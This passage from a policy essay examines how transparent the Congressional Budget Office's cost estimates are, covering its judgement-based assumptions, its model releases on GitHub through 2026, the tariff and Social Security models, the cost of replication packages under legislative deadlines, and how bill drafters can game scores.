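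This score supports Holtz-Eakin's description of the work more than his confidence in prose explanations. CBO's explanation sets out the steps clearly in order but gives no figures for the eligible population, the enrollment rate or the average credit. CBO could state all three in one sentence of the basis of estimate, and a reader could then test the result without any code.

### Counting half of a proposed rule

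Some judgements in a score are conventions that CBO uses to treat similar cases alike. When the administration formally announces a policy it wants to adopt, for instance by publishing a proposed rule, CBO normally includes 50 percent of the estimated effect in its baseline. It counts nothing if officials have only talked about a change, and the full effect once the rule is final.

The convention affects scores because CBO measures a bill against the baseline. CBO (2025) explained in a June letter that if a bill would write a proposed rule into law, its estimate reflects the remaining 50 percent of the rule's effect. A bill that would score as saving $10 billion before an agency proposed the same policy as a rule would score as saving $5 billion after the proposal and nothing once the rule was final, even if the bill's text and every model at CBO stayed the same. In the same letter, which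 ACA Signups reposted, CBO expected the proposed marketplace rule to leave 1.8 million more people uninsured and counted 900,000 of them in its baseline.

The 50 percent adjustment doesn't come from any data set. In a 2007 letter to Representative John Spratt, CBO wrote that the adjustment could stand for an action that is certain to happen but has half the maximum effect, or for an even chance of the full effect. Those are different predictions, and a reader can't tell from the baseline which one CBO means. If the question is whether a rule will happen at all, the half figure is sure to be wrong, though it may still be a reasonable average. An analyst has to decide whether an announcement is official enough to trigger the convention, and also when to depart from it, since CBO has assigned lower probabilities in rare cases.

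Yet outsiders can reproduce this judgement more easily than almost anything else in a score. CBO has published the probability it uses, and anyone who thinks a rule has a 90 percent chance of becoming final can substitute 0.9.

### The revenue from tax enforcement

Judgements about how an agency will carry out a law are harder to check, even afterwards. The 2022 reconciliation act gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) billions of dollars for enforcement. CBO estimated that this would raise an extra $7.1 billion over two years, $2.0 billion in fiscal year 2023 and $5.1 billion in 2024. Clyde compared this total with a Biden administration figure of $1.3 billion and concluded that the government had collected 18 percent of what CBO projected.

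The two figures measure different things. According to CBO, the $1.3 billion came from particular initiatives, such as pursuing high-income people who hadn't filed a return or hadn't paid tax they owed. It also includes collections only through September 6, 2024, a few weeks before the fiscal year ended. The IRS has not tracked all the collections the new money produced, so nobody can calculate the true percentage. It would be 18 percent only if every other use of the money had brought in nothing.

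That doesn't show the estimate was right. In February 2024 CBO lowered its projections of enforcement revenue, partly because the IRS had been slow to hire and train auditors. The IRS also used the funds differently from the plan it had given CBO in 2021. A delay alone can make an estimate like this one badly wrong. If all the revenue had arrived a year late, the total through 2024 would have been $2.0 billion instead of $7.1 billion, even if CBO had been exactly right about how much each auditor would eventually collect.

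This is the kind of error Holtz-Eakin had in mind when he said that implementation is not the stuff of formal models. Someone who replicated the $7.1 billion figure in 2022 would have reproduced the mistake about hiring. But if CBO had published a hiring schedule with the score, members could have compared it with the IRS's actual hiring and anticipated the shortfall.

### Recording a judgement as a number

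The hiring schedule suggests how critics can answer Holtz-Eakin. A judgement that affects a score usually enters the calculation as a number, and CBO could publish that number as a parameter that users can change. Levin's plan for a public model with official assumptions relies on this, and the Show Your Work Act would require CBO to release its assumptions, among other things.

Representative Diane Black nearly made the same reply at the 2018 hearing. She complained about the score of her bill to defund Planned Parenthood, which runs reproductive health clinics. By her account, CBO had assumed that some women would lose access to birth control and Medicaid would cover the babies born as a result. She doubted both assumptions. If CBO had published the share of patients who would not find another clinic and the share of births that Medicaid would cover, she could have substituted her own figures.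 She asked only to see the assumptions and discuss them with the people who made them. Rivlin replied that Congress also wants its score by Wednesday morning, which leaves no time for a dialogue with 435 members.

The critics' reply refutes the literal claim that nobody can reproduce a judgement. A user can enter 0.60 and get the same score without knowing why an analyst chose 60 percent take-up or agreeing with the choice. Treating a judgement as an input works well for the enrollment rate in section 71301, the 50 percent convention and the date when new auditors start work, because the calculation around each number is fairly stable and the user can learn something by changing it. Holtz-Eakin's four behavioral assumptions are nearly a list of parameters already, and he and the critics disagree less about publishing them than about whether to publish the data and software too.

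The reply works badly for terrorism insurance, where the estimate is almost entirely its parameters and a user who changes them gets back little more than her own guess. It also works badly when one judgement depends on another. If a user doubles the enrollment rate for section 71301 but leaves the average credit alone, the model would understate the savings if the extra enrollees were older or poorer and qualified for larger credits, as they might. An analyst who expected higher enrollment would probably have reconsidered both numbers.

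Analysts make some judgements before the model has any number to change. When CBO's analysts decided that the bill on the Indian Health Service only cleared up a confusion, they had no reason to model the extra care that the Service thought the text might require. They could have built a switch for the other reading, but that would have meant estimating the cost of a policy they didn't think the bill contained.

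Even a well-chosen parameter comes with no guide to which values are plausible. CBO generally doesn't quantify the uncertainty in its cost estimates, because doing so would substantially delay them and data on the likelihood of different outcomes are scarcer than data on averages. Holtz-Eakin recalled that when CBO published a fan chart showing the probabilities of larger and smaller deficits, members of Congress asked the agency to get rid of it because they thought it made CBO look as if it didn't know what it was talking about.

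## CBO's case for publishing what is practicable, and what it has released

CBO agrees with Holtz-Eakin that analysts produce estimates and that a model is only one of the tools they might use, as its director told the House Budget Committee in January 2018 (Hall 2018, in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Work in 2017*). He still promised to publish more documentation of CBO's models and to explain better how analysts use them.

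Since then, CBO has held that it should explain its methods widely and release code where practicable, but keep enough time to answer Congress. Later that year, in *Transparency at CBO*, Hall (2018) called the choice a business decision. He told the Senate Budget Committee, "Being transparent has costs", and asked members what they found most useful and how else CBO could provide information about its work.

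The agency's three goals are to "promote a thorough understanding" of its analyses, "help people gauge how estimates might change" and "enhance the credibility" of its work. None of these commits it to letting outsiders reproduce a score. CBO counted 11 types of transparency activity in 2025, one of which was publishing tools and code. It also answered 37 written questions from members, released 51 data files and checked its own accuracy. For fiscal year 2024, it found that it had underestimated revenue by 1 percent and spending by 6 percent.

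CBO also declines, on principle, to release analysis of proposals that their sponsors have not made public, because sponsors need to be able to try out ideas in private. The CBO Show Your Work Act might override this policy, depending on how one reads its clause on individual scores.

### What Hall promised in 2018

Hall was under pressure when he made his promises. In July 2017 the House had voted on an amendment by Representative Scott Perry to cut CBO's budget by 50.4 percent, a figure chosen to match CBO's error on insurance enrollment under the Affordable Care Act. A second amendment would essentially have outsourced CBO's scoring. Both failed, but the National Taxpayers Union credits them with prompting Hall's transparency effort. Two leading members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, complained that Congress too often followed CBO's projections blindly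 (Government Executive 2018).

CBO had 235 employees, and Hall wanted to add 20 by 2021, partly to answer Congress faster and partly to publish more. In May, CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing* (2018) listed eight projects under way. By September, several were finished, according to Hall. CBO had built three interactive tools, published overviews of its tax, long-term budget and health insurance models, and posted code for parts of two research papers. Almost all of its employees had spent some time on this work.

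One of the tools shows how CBO projects discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress approves each year. CBO expected the tool to help researchers replicate the methods behind roughly 40 percent of its formal cost estimates, and still offers an updated version.

The arithmetic behind such an estimate can be simple. Suppose a bill authorizes $100 million a year for hearing clinics, and the agency in charge usually spends half of each year's money in the first year, 30 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third. If Congress provides the full amount each year, spending will be $50 million in the first year, $80 million in the second and $100 million in the third. These figures are invented, but a reader who knew the real spending rates could check an estimate like this in a few minutes.

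Disputed scores are rarely this simple, and CBO's promises about its larger models were harder to keep. In September 2018, Hall planned to publish documentation and some code within a year for models of health insurance choices, the long-term budget, business investment and the costs of Medicare beneficiaries. Of these, only the business investment model appears by name among the code repositories in CBO's 2026 report. For health insurance, the report lists a model of premium growth whose results feed the main simulation, but not the simulation itself.

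CBO's list of repositories today includes only one input to the insurance simulation, the model that started the argument in 2017. That doesn't prove CBO broke its promise, because it had promised code only for "key aspects" of the models and has published some code elsewhere on its website.

### Code on GitHub, 2020 to 2025

CBO opened a GitHub page in May 2020. *CBO's Use of GitHub* (Perese 2023), by CBO's senior adviser for data science and transparency, quotes an internal policy that encourages division heads to post data, code and documentation there "to the extent practicable". If a division head sees value in releasing some code, the research director checks whether the results replicate and whether the files contain anything sensitive.

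The policy therefore sets strict standards for the quality of a release but lets each division decide how much to release. Nobody at CBO has to publish a model, even if many scores depend on it. The Show Your Work Act would instead require CBO to publish every model, including those with messy code.

Three and a half years after opening the page, CBO had four repositories on it. A repository is a project folder that keeps a history of changes, and it may hold a model or just a program for cleaning data. One of the four evaluated the accuracy of past projections, and another corrected for underreported benefits in a household survey. The other two held models. CapTax estimates how heavily federal taxes fall on the income from new investments, and *debtwelfare* contains the simulations from a research paper on government debt. None of the four was a package for reproducing a bill's score.

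CBO meant people to run the models it released. Its CapTax instructions explain how to recreate the software environment CBO used, down to the version of each external package, and the instructions for *debtwelfare* are similar. A newer version of a package can change a result even if the model hasn't changed. Someone who follows the instructions and gets a different number can rule out package versions as the cause.

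CBO continued to release models slowly. In the summer of 2025, libertylensecon counted six models, though an undated copy of CBO's GitHub page lists eight repositories, including the one that evaluates past projections. At a hearing that November, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, cited the work of scoring that year's reconciliation bill and promised more models in 2026.

### The models released in February 2026

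CBO quickly kept that promise, releasing code for ten models between February 17 and 24, 2026. The last column of this table is an interpretation based on CBO's short descriptions of the models.

| Model | What CBO uses it for | Place in a score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional Tariff Analysis | Budgetary effects of tariffs | Produces the main estimate |
| Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Payment Increase | Cost of temporary increases in doctors' fees | Produces the main estimate |
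| SPR Sales | Budget effects of selling oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve | Could produce the main estimate |
| Permitting | Effect of permit rules on private investment | Supplies an input |
| Discount Factors | Converting future payments into present values | Supplies an input |
| State Unemployment Rate | Which states qualify for extended unemployment benefits | Supplies an input |
| Sanctions Penalty | Future revenue from civil settlements | Mainly the baseline |
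| Social Security Trust Funds | Balances of the two trust funds | Mainly the baseline |
| Markov-Switching Macrosimulation | Uncertainty of the economic forecast | None directly |
| Maintenance Delay | Maintenance of conventional Navy ships | None directly |

The Medicare model is perhaps the best example of what the critics asked for. Congress could vote repeatedly on temporary fee increases for doctors, and a public model would let an aide compare several versions before asking CBO for a score. The Navy model could be just as well written without helping anyone estimate a bill's cost.

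By April CBO counted 25 repositories in all. Besides the ten new models, its report describes four repositories with updated code related to the baseline and four for preparing Medicare and Medicaid data. The other seven probably include older projects such as *debtwelfare*. So not all 25 repositories are models, and their number is a poor measure of how much of CBO's scoring outsiders can reproduce.

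CBO has also set up an Open Data Repository on GitHub, which presents its published data in a form that programmers and AI agents can use directly. It includes several editions of the data, so a researcher can see how a projection changed from one to the next, but it contains no model that would explain the change.

### What the Social Security model can show

The Social Security Trust Funds Model projects the balances of two funds, one for retired workers and survivors and one for disabled workers. Its published counterpart is probably CBO's *Social Security Trust Funds* (2026), a two-page table from the same month. The table's best-known projection is that the retirement fund will run out in 2032.

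Readers can check that date without code. CBO projects that the fund will hold $384 billion at the end of fiscal year 2031 and pay out $525 billion more than it receives in 2032. That would leave it about $141 billion short. CBO's table gives $142 billion because it uses unrounded figures. Readers can check every earlier year in the table the same way.

The difficult part of projecting the fund's balance is projecting the money going in and out, which includes payroll taxes, income taxes on benefits, interest and the benefits themselves. CBO describes the model only as a way to project balances, so it is unclear whether the model calculates these flows or takes them from other models. If it takes them as given, an outsider who runs it can check the bookkeeping but will learn little about why the fund is running out.

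Small changes in the flows can move the date. CBO expects the two funds together to collect about $9.3 trillion in payroll taxes from 2027 through 2032. An extra $142 billion in revenue for the retirement fund, about 1.5 percent of that total, would keep it going into 2033 even without counting interest. In its January 2025 baseline, CBO had expected the fund to last until 2033. To find out why the date moved, a researcher would need to know which flows CBO had revised and what had changed in the models or data behind them.

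CBO uses a different kind of model for the longer term. Molly Dahl testified to the Senate Budget Committee that its 75-year projections start with a representative sample of individuals and simulate what happens to them over time. A proposal to raise the retirement age would change when people in the sample stop working and claim benefits. A model of fund balances could use the resulting totals, but it could not calculate them without also simulating those decisions.

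### What the tariff model can show

CBO has explained the tariff model much more fully. It released the code in February and a 37-page slide deck in May, *CBO's Conventional Tariff Analysis Model* (2026), that sets out the equations, the data and the sources of the main assumptions. The tariff model is also a better test of CBO's openness, because customs duties are a tax that CBO estimates without JCT.

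The model takes in the value of imports of each product from each country, current tariff rates, CBO's projections of import growth and a new set of tariff rates. It calculates the value of imports under the new rates and the change in tariff revenue. The trade data come from the Census Bureau, so an outsider should not need tax returns or health records to use the model.

Buyers in the model respond to a tariff in three ways. If the United States puts a tariff on Brazilian coffee, they buy more coffee from Colombia or Mexico. They also switch from coffee to other beverages, such as tea, and from imported beverages to American ones. For the first of these responses, the model uses this formula:

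*Country's new share of the product = old share × (average price ÷ that country's price including tariff)^elasticity*

The average price is an index of the tariff-inclusive prices from all foreign sources. The elasticity measures how readily buyers switch between supplier countries. Two similar formulas then calculate how much further the country's sales fall because people buy less imported coffee, or fewer imported drinks, overall. Strictly, the first formula gives an amount relative to total purchases of the product, and these amounts need not add up to exactly one after a tariff.

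CBO sets the average long-run elasticity for switching between supplier countries at 5, based on a survey of published research. It uses two-thirds of that value for switching between products within an industry and half for switching to American goods. Finding new suppliers takes time, so the elasticity for switching countries starts at 1.4 in the first year and rises to 5 over ten years, and the other two rise with it.

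For example, suppose the United States imports $100 million of coffee a year, half of it from Brazil, and puts a 20 percent tariff on the Brazilian half. For simplicity, assume that it imports no other beverages and that pre-tariff coffee prices don't change.

| | Imports from Brazil | Tariff revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | $50 million | $10.0 million |
| First-year elasticities | $41 million | $8.2 million |
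| Long-run elasticities | $24 million | $4.8 million |

An estimate that ignored buyers' reactions would predict about twice as much long-run revenue as the model does. A critic who thought 5 was too high could enter 3 instead and see how the revenue changed. JCT's critics cannot do this with its elasticity of taxable income, which JCT has not disclosed.

The real model also varies the elasticities across 108 industries. In the long run, the elasticity for changing countries is 1.7 for tobacco products and 13.3 for petroleum and coal products. CBO takes the differences from four published studies, then shifts the whole set of values so that their average is 5. Someone who disagrees with an industry's value can therefore look up its source. However, the studies provide little evidence about tariff increases as large as those since early 2025. CBO acknowledges that the United States has not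 changed tariffs by this much in decades and that buyers could react more or less strongly than CBO assumes.

Still, much of the work happens before and after the model runs. Someone first has to turn a policy into a tariff rate for each product from each country. Goods that qualify under the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada may enter duty-free, and some tariffs apply only to the steel, aluminum or copper inside a product. An outsider who got one of these exceptions wrong could run the same code as CBO and get a very different answer.

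After running the model, CBO adjusts the revenue for tariffs that start partway through a year, for goods already on ships, and for importers who may pay up to 45 days after their goods clear customs. It also subtracts an offset for lower income and payroll taxes, as JCT did for the headphone tax in the hearing-care example. The model covers one period at a time, so CBO runs it 11 times, with different elasticities and import levels, to get an 11-year projection.

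CBO names two published analyses in which it used the model. In November 2025, it estimated that the tariff increases since January 2025 would reduce deficits by $3 trillion through 2035. In March 2026, it estimated that ending the tariffs imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would increase deficits by $2 trillion through 2036. CBO calls the public code "a version" of its model, and it does not claim in the slides that a user can reproduce either figure with that code. An outsider trying to do so would also need the tariff rates CBO entered and the size of each adjustment it made afterwards.

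### Can anyone follow a score from end to end?

The critics welcomed the February releases but did not think they were enough. The newsletter Libertylensecon called them "real, tangible progress" and thought the range of subjects suggested a renewed commitment to transparency. But it objected that the repositories are components of a much larger system. A reader can now inspect some of these components but cannot follow an estimate from them to the final score. The newsletter gave the example of the tariff model, whose results feed into CBO's wider budget projections and interact with its estimates of the economy.

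CBO answers some of this in its slides from May. The model holds the size of the economy fixed, and CBO combines its results with those of other models to estimate effects on prices, productivity and growth. The slides also list the adjustments for timing and taxes. Readers can now follow reasonably well how CBO gets from a tariff rate to a budget estimate, but they do not have the numbers needed to do the calculation themselves.

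For a simple tariff bill, CBO could easily close that gap by publishing the file of tariff rates it used and a spreadsheet of its adjustments. An outsider could then run the model, apply the adjustments and see whether she got CBO's conventional estimate. If she didn't, she could at least tell whether the difference arose in the model or afterwards. The list of rates might run to thousands of lines, but CBO has to prepare it anyway to run the model.

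Health insurance is much harder. In a second set of answers to the House Budget Committee, also titled *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing* (2018), CBO explained that the CBO and JCT models for health insurance estimates often use one another's results, and that analysts fill any gaps with their own estimates. An outsider with all of CBO's code would therefore get stuck at the first step that needed a result from JCT or an analyst's own estimate.

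The committee also asked why CBO didn't publish every assumption behind a cost estimate. CBO replied that it explains the key elements, but that the pace of legislation generally rules out detailed documentation. That is a fair reason not to write 50 pages about each bill, but a less convincing one for leaving out numbers that analysts have already entered in a spreadsheet, such as the enrollment rate for section 71301.

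The critics' demand for end-to-end transparency is strongest where a few large scores decide what Congress can pass. The discretionary estimates that CBO's tool covers may be the easiest to follow from start to finish, but the arguments in 2017 and 2025 were about insurance subsidies, Medicaid and taxes, which rely on CBO's most complicated models or on JCT's models. CBO has mostly released models that are smaller and easier to separate from the rest of its work. That is a sensible place to start, but counting repositories overstates progress on the scores that matter most.

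### What JCT and the UK's budget office publish

JCT has released nothing comparable to what CBO has. It has not published its main tax model or the elasticities and weights that its critics want to see. According to Libertylensecon, CBO's progress makes JCT's lack of disclosure more conspicuous.

CBO nevertheless gives JCT detailed information about its economic forecast and revenue projections. The two agencies also work together on subjects such as health care and immigration, where a bill often affects both taxes and spending. Each can therefore question the other's work in a way that outsiders cannot, but this is not an independent review because the agencies depend on each other's figures.

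The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the government's budgets, publishes its macroeconomic model. This helps people understand how the OBR forecasts growth, inflation and tax receipts, but it would not let them reproduce the estimated cost of a particular tax cut, which depends on much more detailed evidence about the people who pay the tax. In this respect the OBR's model is closer to CBO's forecasting models than to the tariff model.

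The OBR's treatment of uncertainty may be the more useful example for CBO. In its 2018 questions, the House committee noted that since December 2014 the OBR had rated the uncertainty in individual policy estimates that came from data, modeling and behavior, said which of these mattered most, and given an overall rating. CBO replied that the OBR's chairman had explained the system to CBO staff, and that it was looking for ways to discuss uncertainty more systematically. In 2026, CBO still described particular sources of uncertainty in words in its cost estimates, where it thought this applicable.

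A rating of this kind would be easy to add to the hearing-care score. The service records are fairly good data and the survival model is routine, so both might get a low rating for uncertainty. Behavior would get a high rating, because nobody knows how many eligible veterans would claim the payment. A member of Congress skimming the estimate would then know to ask about the 60 percent take-up rate without reading the code.

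## Whether replicable estimates can be produced on a legislature's timetable

An analyst might rate the uncertainty in the hearing-care score in ten minutes, but preparing files that let a stranger reproduce the score could take her days, and Congress may not wait. Swagel reported in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations* (April 2025) that CBO finishes a cost estimate before the floor vote in almost all cases. It might not keep up that record if every estimate required a replication package.

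In January 2026, CBO told the House Budget Committee that making results replicable takes "significant time and expertise", even when confidential data are not an obstacle. CBO did not say how many hours or dollars it takes, so judging the claim has to start with the tasks involved.

### What a package adds to an analyst's work

Suppose the analyst has just finished the hearing-care estimate. Her program works on her own computer, but it reads files from a folder that nobody outside CBO can open, and it still contains a calculation for a draft the sponsor abandoned. She first has to remove any code the final number doesn't use. Then she has to document the inputs, including which similar programs the 60 percent take-up rate came from and which edition of the baseline included the $10 million of hearing care. Outsiders won't know these details, even if her colleagues do.

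Next she has to find out which files CBO may release. The agency has more than 20 active data-use agreements with other federal agencies, and she may need to ask the Department of Veterans Affairs whether a table of eligible veterans by age reveals too much about small groups. The department has no particular reason to answer quickly. After that, someone who didn't write the program should run it on a clean computer to check that it produces $680 million in spending. The first attempt may well fail because a file is missing. Once the package is public, people will write in with questions, some about real errors and some that the instructions already answer.

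A careful office would do some of this work anyway. A colleague who tests the program may catch a mistake before the score comes out, and good documentation helps whoever inherits the program when its author leaves. Critics argue that these benefits would make up for part of the work replication requires. CBO's staff also use AI tools to write code and documentation, which should make those tasks faster, though CBO didn't tell the committee how much time the tools save. Clearing data and answering users depend more on other people, so they will be harder to speed up.

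### Opening a model once and packaging every bill

Most of the work of opening a standing model comes at the start. Now that the tariff model's code is public, for example, the next tariff bill would need only a small package. Released code can also stay useful for years. Representative Lloyd Smucker pointed out to CBO that the Budget Lab at Yale had used the code of CBO's capital tax model to build its own open model.

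CBO objects that its models need frequent updates, and someone has to test each new version before releasing it. But updating a public model should be much easier than opening it for the first time. Similarly, when Representative Blake Moore asked at a November 2025 hearing whether updating the baseline more often would make each update easier, Swagel conceded that it probably would to some degree, according to the House Budget Committee's *Top Moments* (2025).

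The cost of packaging individual bills, by contrast, grows with CBO's workload. CBO published about 1,100 cost estimates in 2024. If each package had taken one person one day, the work would have occupied five people for a year, assuming 220 working days each. For 2026, Swagel requested $65.6 million in pay and benefits for the equivalent of 278 full-time positions, or about $236,000 each. Five more people would cost about $1.2 million, less than 2 percent of his total request of $75.8 million. At three days per package, CBO would need 15 people and about $3.5 million.

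Individual estimates can differ widely from these averages. An analyst might package a simple estimate of discretionary spending in an hour, but a health insurance estimate could take weeks. New staff couldn't do the work alone, because the analysts who made the estimate would have to explain it to them, probably while scoring the next bill. The cost still looks affordable, but finding time before a vote is much harder.

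### A bill that keeps changing

Suppose a committee sends CBO the hearing-care bill on a Monday and the vote is two weeks later, on working day 11. The first estimate takes five days, and a package takes three more. The sponsors redraft the bill four times, changing the size of the payment or the standard of proof, and each redraft takes one more day to estimate. For simplicity, each new draft arrives as soon as the analyst is ready for it.

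| Approach | Score of final draft ready | Package for final draft ready |
|---|---|---|
| No packages | Day 9 | Never |
| One analyst packages every version before scoring the next | Day 21 | Day 24 |
| The same, but each package after the first takes one day | Day 15 | Day 16 |
| One analyst packages only the final version | Day 9 | Day 12 |
| A second analyst builds the package alongside | Day 9 | Day 10 |

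If one analyst packages every version in turn, she finishes the final score two weeks after the vote. Even if the later packages take only a day each because most of the files haven't changed, she finishes four days after it.

Packaging only the final version avoids this. The score is ready on day 9, as it would be without any packages, and the package follows the day after the vote. The analyst spends three days on packaging instead of 15. The public gets no packages for the four superseded drafts, but this is a small loss, since anyone who wants to know what a larger payment would have cost can change the payment amount in the final package and rerun it.

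With a second analyst, CBO could publish the package before the vote. She would start on day 6, finish a package for the first version on day 8 and update it on day 10, a Friday. Members' aides would have the weekend to use it, which is probably enough time to try a different take-up rate but not to check the survival model.

Nobody knows which version is final until the vote, so an amendment on Friday afternoon would make the package out of date. For the 2025 defense authorization bill, CBO reviewed 3,563 proposed amendments, mostly to determine whether each would affect revenue or direct spending (spending that doesn't depend on annual appropriations). At three days each, preparing packages for all of them would have taken one person almost 49 years. A sensible rule would exempt quick answers like these, but the CBO Show Your Work Act doesn't clearly do so.

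A large bill can also change after one chamber has passed it. When CBO scored the House's version of the reconciliation bill in June 2025, the American Action Forum warned that the Senate would probably change it. The final version became law a month later. If the package for the June score had taken four weeks to prepare, it would have covered a version that Congress had already replaced.

Some estimates take so long that spending three more days packaging them would make little difference. In January 2026, CBO expected to need until late spring to give a range of effects for a bill on how Medicare pays for cancer drugs and other complex therapies.

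### Swagel's explanation for the lack of code

When asked at the November 2025 hearing why CBO had posted so little code, Swagel pointed to the demands of scoring the reconciliation act, according to libertylensecon. This is believable for 2025, because he also said that reconciliation had "crowded out" an update to the baseline, which is much closer to CBO's core work than posting code. If CBO was too busy for that update, it was probably also too busy to prepare a tariff model for outside users.

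Critics replied that a bill from 2025 couldn't explain the earlier years. CBO had posted only four repositories by late 2023, which supports their argument. CBO could answer that it was busy then too. It published more cost estimates in 2024 than in 2025, although none of the laws it named as its main work for 2024 was as sweeping as the reconciliation act. But if CBO is too busy every year, no particular bill is to blame. Scoring has a deadline and publishing code doesn't, so publishing code will usually be put off when the same people have to do both. That is the case at CBO, which spreads this work across its divisions and has no dedicated transparency team.

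CBO's releases in February 2026 suggest that priorities matter as well as time. Its staff kept Swagel's promise of more models in the same month that they published the annual budget and economic outlook, one of the agency's biggest jobs.

CBO told the committee that dedicated funding for transparency would help, but its 2026 request didn't propose any positions for publishing models. Of the 15 people Swagel wanted to hire, nine would expand CBO's analysis of subjects such as health care and border security, two would help it produce estimates and advice faster, and four would work on editing, legal questions, IT security and outreach. When Congress held CBO at about 270 employees in 2025, the agency prioritized cost estimates, help with drafting and economic analysis, and put off hiring and some IT improvements. A small team that could not be reassigned to urgent scores would solve much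 of this problem. Five people at CBO's average cost would take up about a fifth of the $5.8 million increase Swagel requested.

### The House vote without a score in 2017

The House passed the American Health Care Act on May 4, 2017, without waiting for even an ordinary score. CBO and JCT published their estimate of that version on May 24. Jensen wrote the same day that the House had to vote without a score "because the CBO does not share its economic models." He argued that if the models had been open, Congress and the public could have spent the previous seven years using them to make better policy.

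He was wrong about why the House voted without a score. Its leaders chose the date, and members could have had the official estimate by waiting less than three weeks. An open model might have given them a rough figure sooner, but someone would have had to turn the latest amendments into inputs. One amendment let states seek waivers from some of the ACA's insurance rules, so before running any simulation, an analyst would have had to guess which states would seek them. Outsiders would also have needed JCT's tax model or a substitute.

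Members also had a recent score of an earlier version. On March 23, CBO published an estimate that accounted for amendments and lowered the projected savings from $337 billion to $150 billion. The May estimate lowered the savings further, to $119 billion, but hardly changed the projected coverage loss for 2026. An outsider with a public model might have spotted some of that last $31 billion drop before the vote, but the March score was already a fairly good guide.

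Jensen's point about the previous seven years is much stronger. Medicaid, insurance subsidies and the mandate were familiar long before 2017. If congressional staff had been able to use an open model since 2010, they could have compared designs without time pressure and learned roughly which ones saved money. The Congressional Research Service now does something like this with open tax models. An open model already in place could have improved the bill that reached the floor, even if it couldn't have produced an official score by May 4. A rule requiring CBO to publish a package with each score would have delayed the May estimate further.

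### Publishing later, or for fewer estimates

The simplest compromise is to let CBO publish the package after the vote. That would be too late to inform the vote, but Congress often amends or renews its laws, and CBO reuses its methods. If Congress decided two years later to raise the hearing-care payment, outsiders would have had plenty of time to look for mistakes in the survival model.

CBO already explains some of its work on this sort of schedule. The 2025 reconciliation act became law on July 4, and CBO published its estimate of the final version on July 21. Its paper on how it estimated the law's economic effects came out on February 20, 2026, more than seven months after enactment (CBO 2026). That isn't slow for a technical paper, but a replication rule without a deadline could easily produce the same delay or a longer one. A 90-day limit, for example, would let analysts get through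 the busiest period and still document their work while they remembered it.

Some critics would start with replication packages for reports that CBO publishes regularly, such as its budget and economic outlook. These are easier to plan for because the law requires a new baseline by February 15 each year, and staff can reuse much of the previous year's code. Packages for the baseline would also help people understand scores. But the baseline covers almost everything CBO models, including taxes and health insurance, so a full package might be harder to produce than one for most bills. CBO has begun with smaller pieces, such as its premium growth model, which lets users reproduce its projections of private insurance premiums. Adding one component at a time seems more realistic than opening the whole baseline at once.

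A size threshold would concentrate replication on the bills with the largest effects. House rules already call for macroeconomic analysis of bills whose gross effect on the budget exceeds 0.25 percent of GDP in any year of the ten-year period. Critics suggest a threshold of perhaps 0.1 percent for replication, which Congress could lower as more models became public. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, these thresholds are $75 billion and $30 billion a year. The hearing-care bill would be far below both.

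The choice of threshold could decide whether a disputed score is covered. CBO estimated in 2017 that repealing the insurance mandate would save an average of about $34 billion a year, or 0.17 percent of what was then a roughly $20 trillion economy. A separate repeal bill would probably have needed a package under the critics' threshold but not under the existing one.

Size is a poor guide to how much work a package would take, however. In 2026 two Senate committees released a draft reconciliation bill late one night, and CBO's estimate was public by the next day, according to *CBO Scores FY 2026 Reconciliation at $72 Billion* from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a think tank. The bill would appropriate $72 billion, and CBO estimated that it would add $72 billion to deficits over ten years. Most of that estimate is simple arithmetic. The bill would fall below the critics'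 threshold if agencies spent the money evenly over four years and exceed it if they spent most of it in one year, but an analyst could package the estimate quickly either way.

A threshold also wouldn't solve the problem of deadlines. It would spare CBO hundreds of small packages but still require them for the bills that keep analysts busiest. The rule on macroeconomic analysis already has this problem. The House passed its version of the reconciliation bill in May 2025, but CBO didn't publish its estimate of that version with economic effects until June 17. A threshold would therefore work best with a deadline some weeks after the vote, so that CBO could finish scoring the few large bills before it owed packages for them. If Congress also paid for a small team, CBO could probably meet such a rule without slowing its scores, though members would still vote on the largest bills before outsiders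 could replicate the numbers.

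## Whether published models get corrected or exploited

Once CBO publishes a model, anyone can look for its weak points. Supporters of the CBO Show Your Work Act expect outsiders to report what they find, so that the model improves. Skeptics expect the people whose bills CBO scores to keep quiet and game the model, which means designing a bill to get a good estimate without the good outcome.

The same flaw can be corrected or exploited. Suppose the model behind the hearing-care score assumes that 60 percent of eligible veterans will claim, however large the payment is. A sponsor who doubled the payment to $3,000 would get a score based on 60,000 claimants. If the larger payment actually attracted 75,000, the score would be about $360 million too low over ten years. A group that wants smaller deficits would have good reason to report the flaw, but the sponsor and the veterans' groups would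 not. The outcome would depend on who noticed the flaw first and how quickly CBO fixed the model.

### Gaming without published code

Drafters can already game a score without seeing any code, because some of CBO's most important rules, such as the ten-year window, are public. The original hearing-care bill starts payments in the second year and adds $275 million to deficits within the window. If the sponsor delayed the start until the sixth year, spending within the window would fall to $360 million. The headphone tax would still raise $405 million, so the bill would appear to reduce deficits by $45 million. But each year after the window, the payments would cost $80 million and the tax would raise only $45 million, so the bill would add $350 million to deficits in its second decade.

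A drafter can also schedule savings that a later Congress may cancel. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 limited the growth of premiums in Part D, Medicare's prescription drug program, to 6 percent a year through 2029. From 2030, premiums must cover at least 20 percent of the program's costs. Congress added that floor "to contain the budget score", according to American Enterprise Institute commentary in EIN Presswire's *AEI Political Insights from the 2026 Social Security and Medicare Trustees Reports* (2026). Medicare's trustees expect the base premium to jump from $46.44 in 2029 to $68.93 in 2030, and CRFB's *Part D Costs on the Rise Due to IRA's Benefit Redesign* already discusses ways to avoid this "premium cliff". The floor was sensible financing if Congress lets premiums rise, but otherwise its main effect was to improve the score.

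Sponsors can also ask CBO for private estimates of several drafts and introduce the one with the lowest score. Suppose four versions of the hearing-care bill would each cost $275 million, but CBO's estimates are $335 million, $285 million, $255 million and $225 million. The estimates are right on average, but even if everyone acts honestly, the sponsor will choose the last version, which CBO has underestimated by $50 million.

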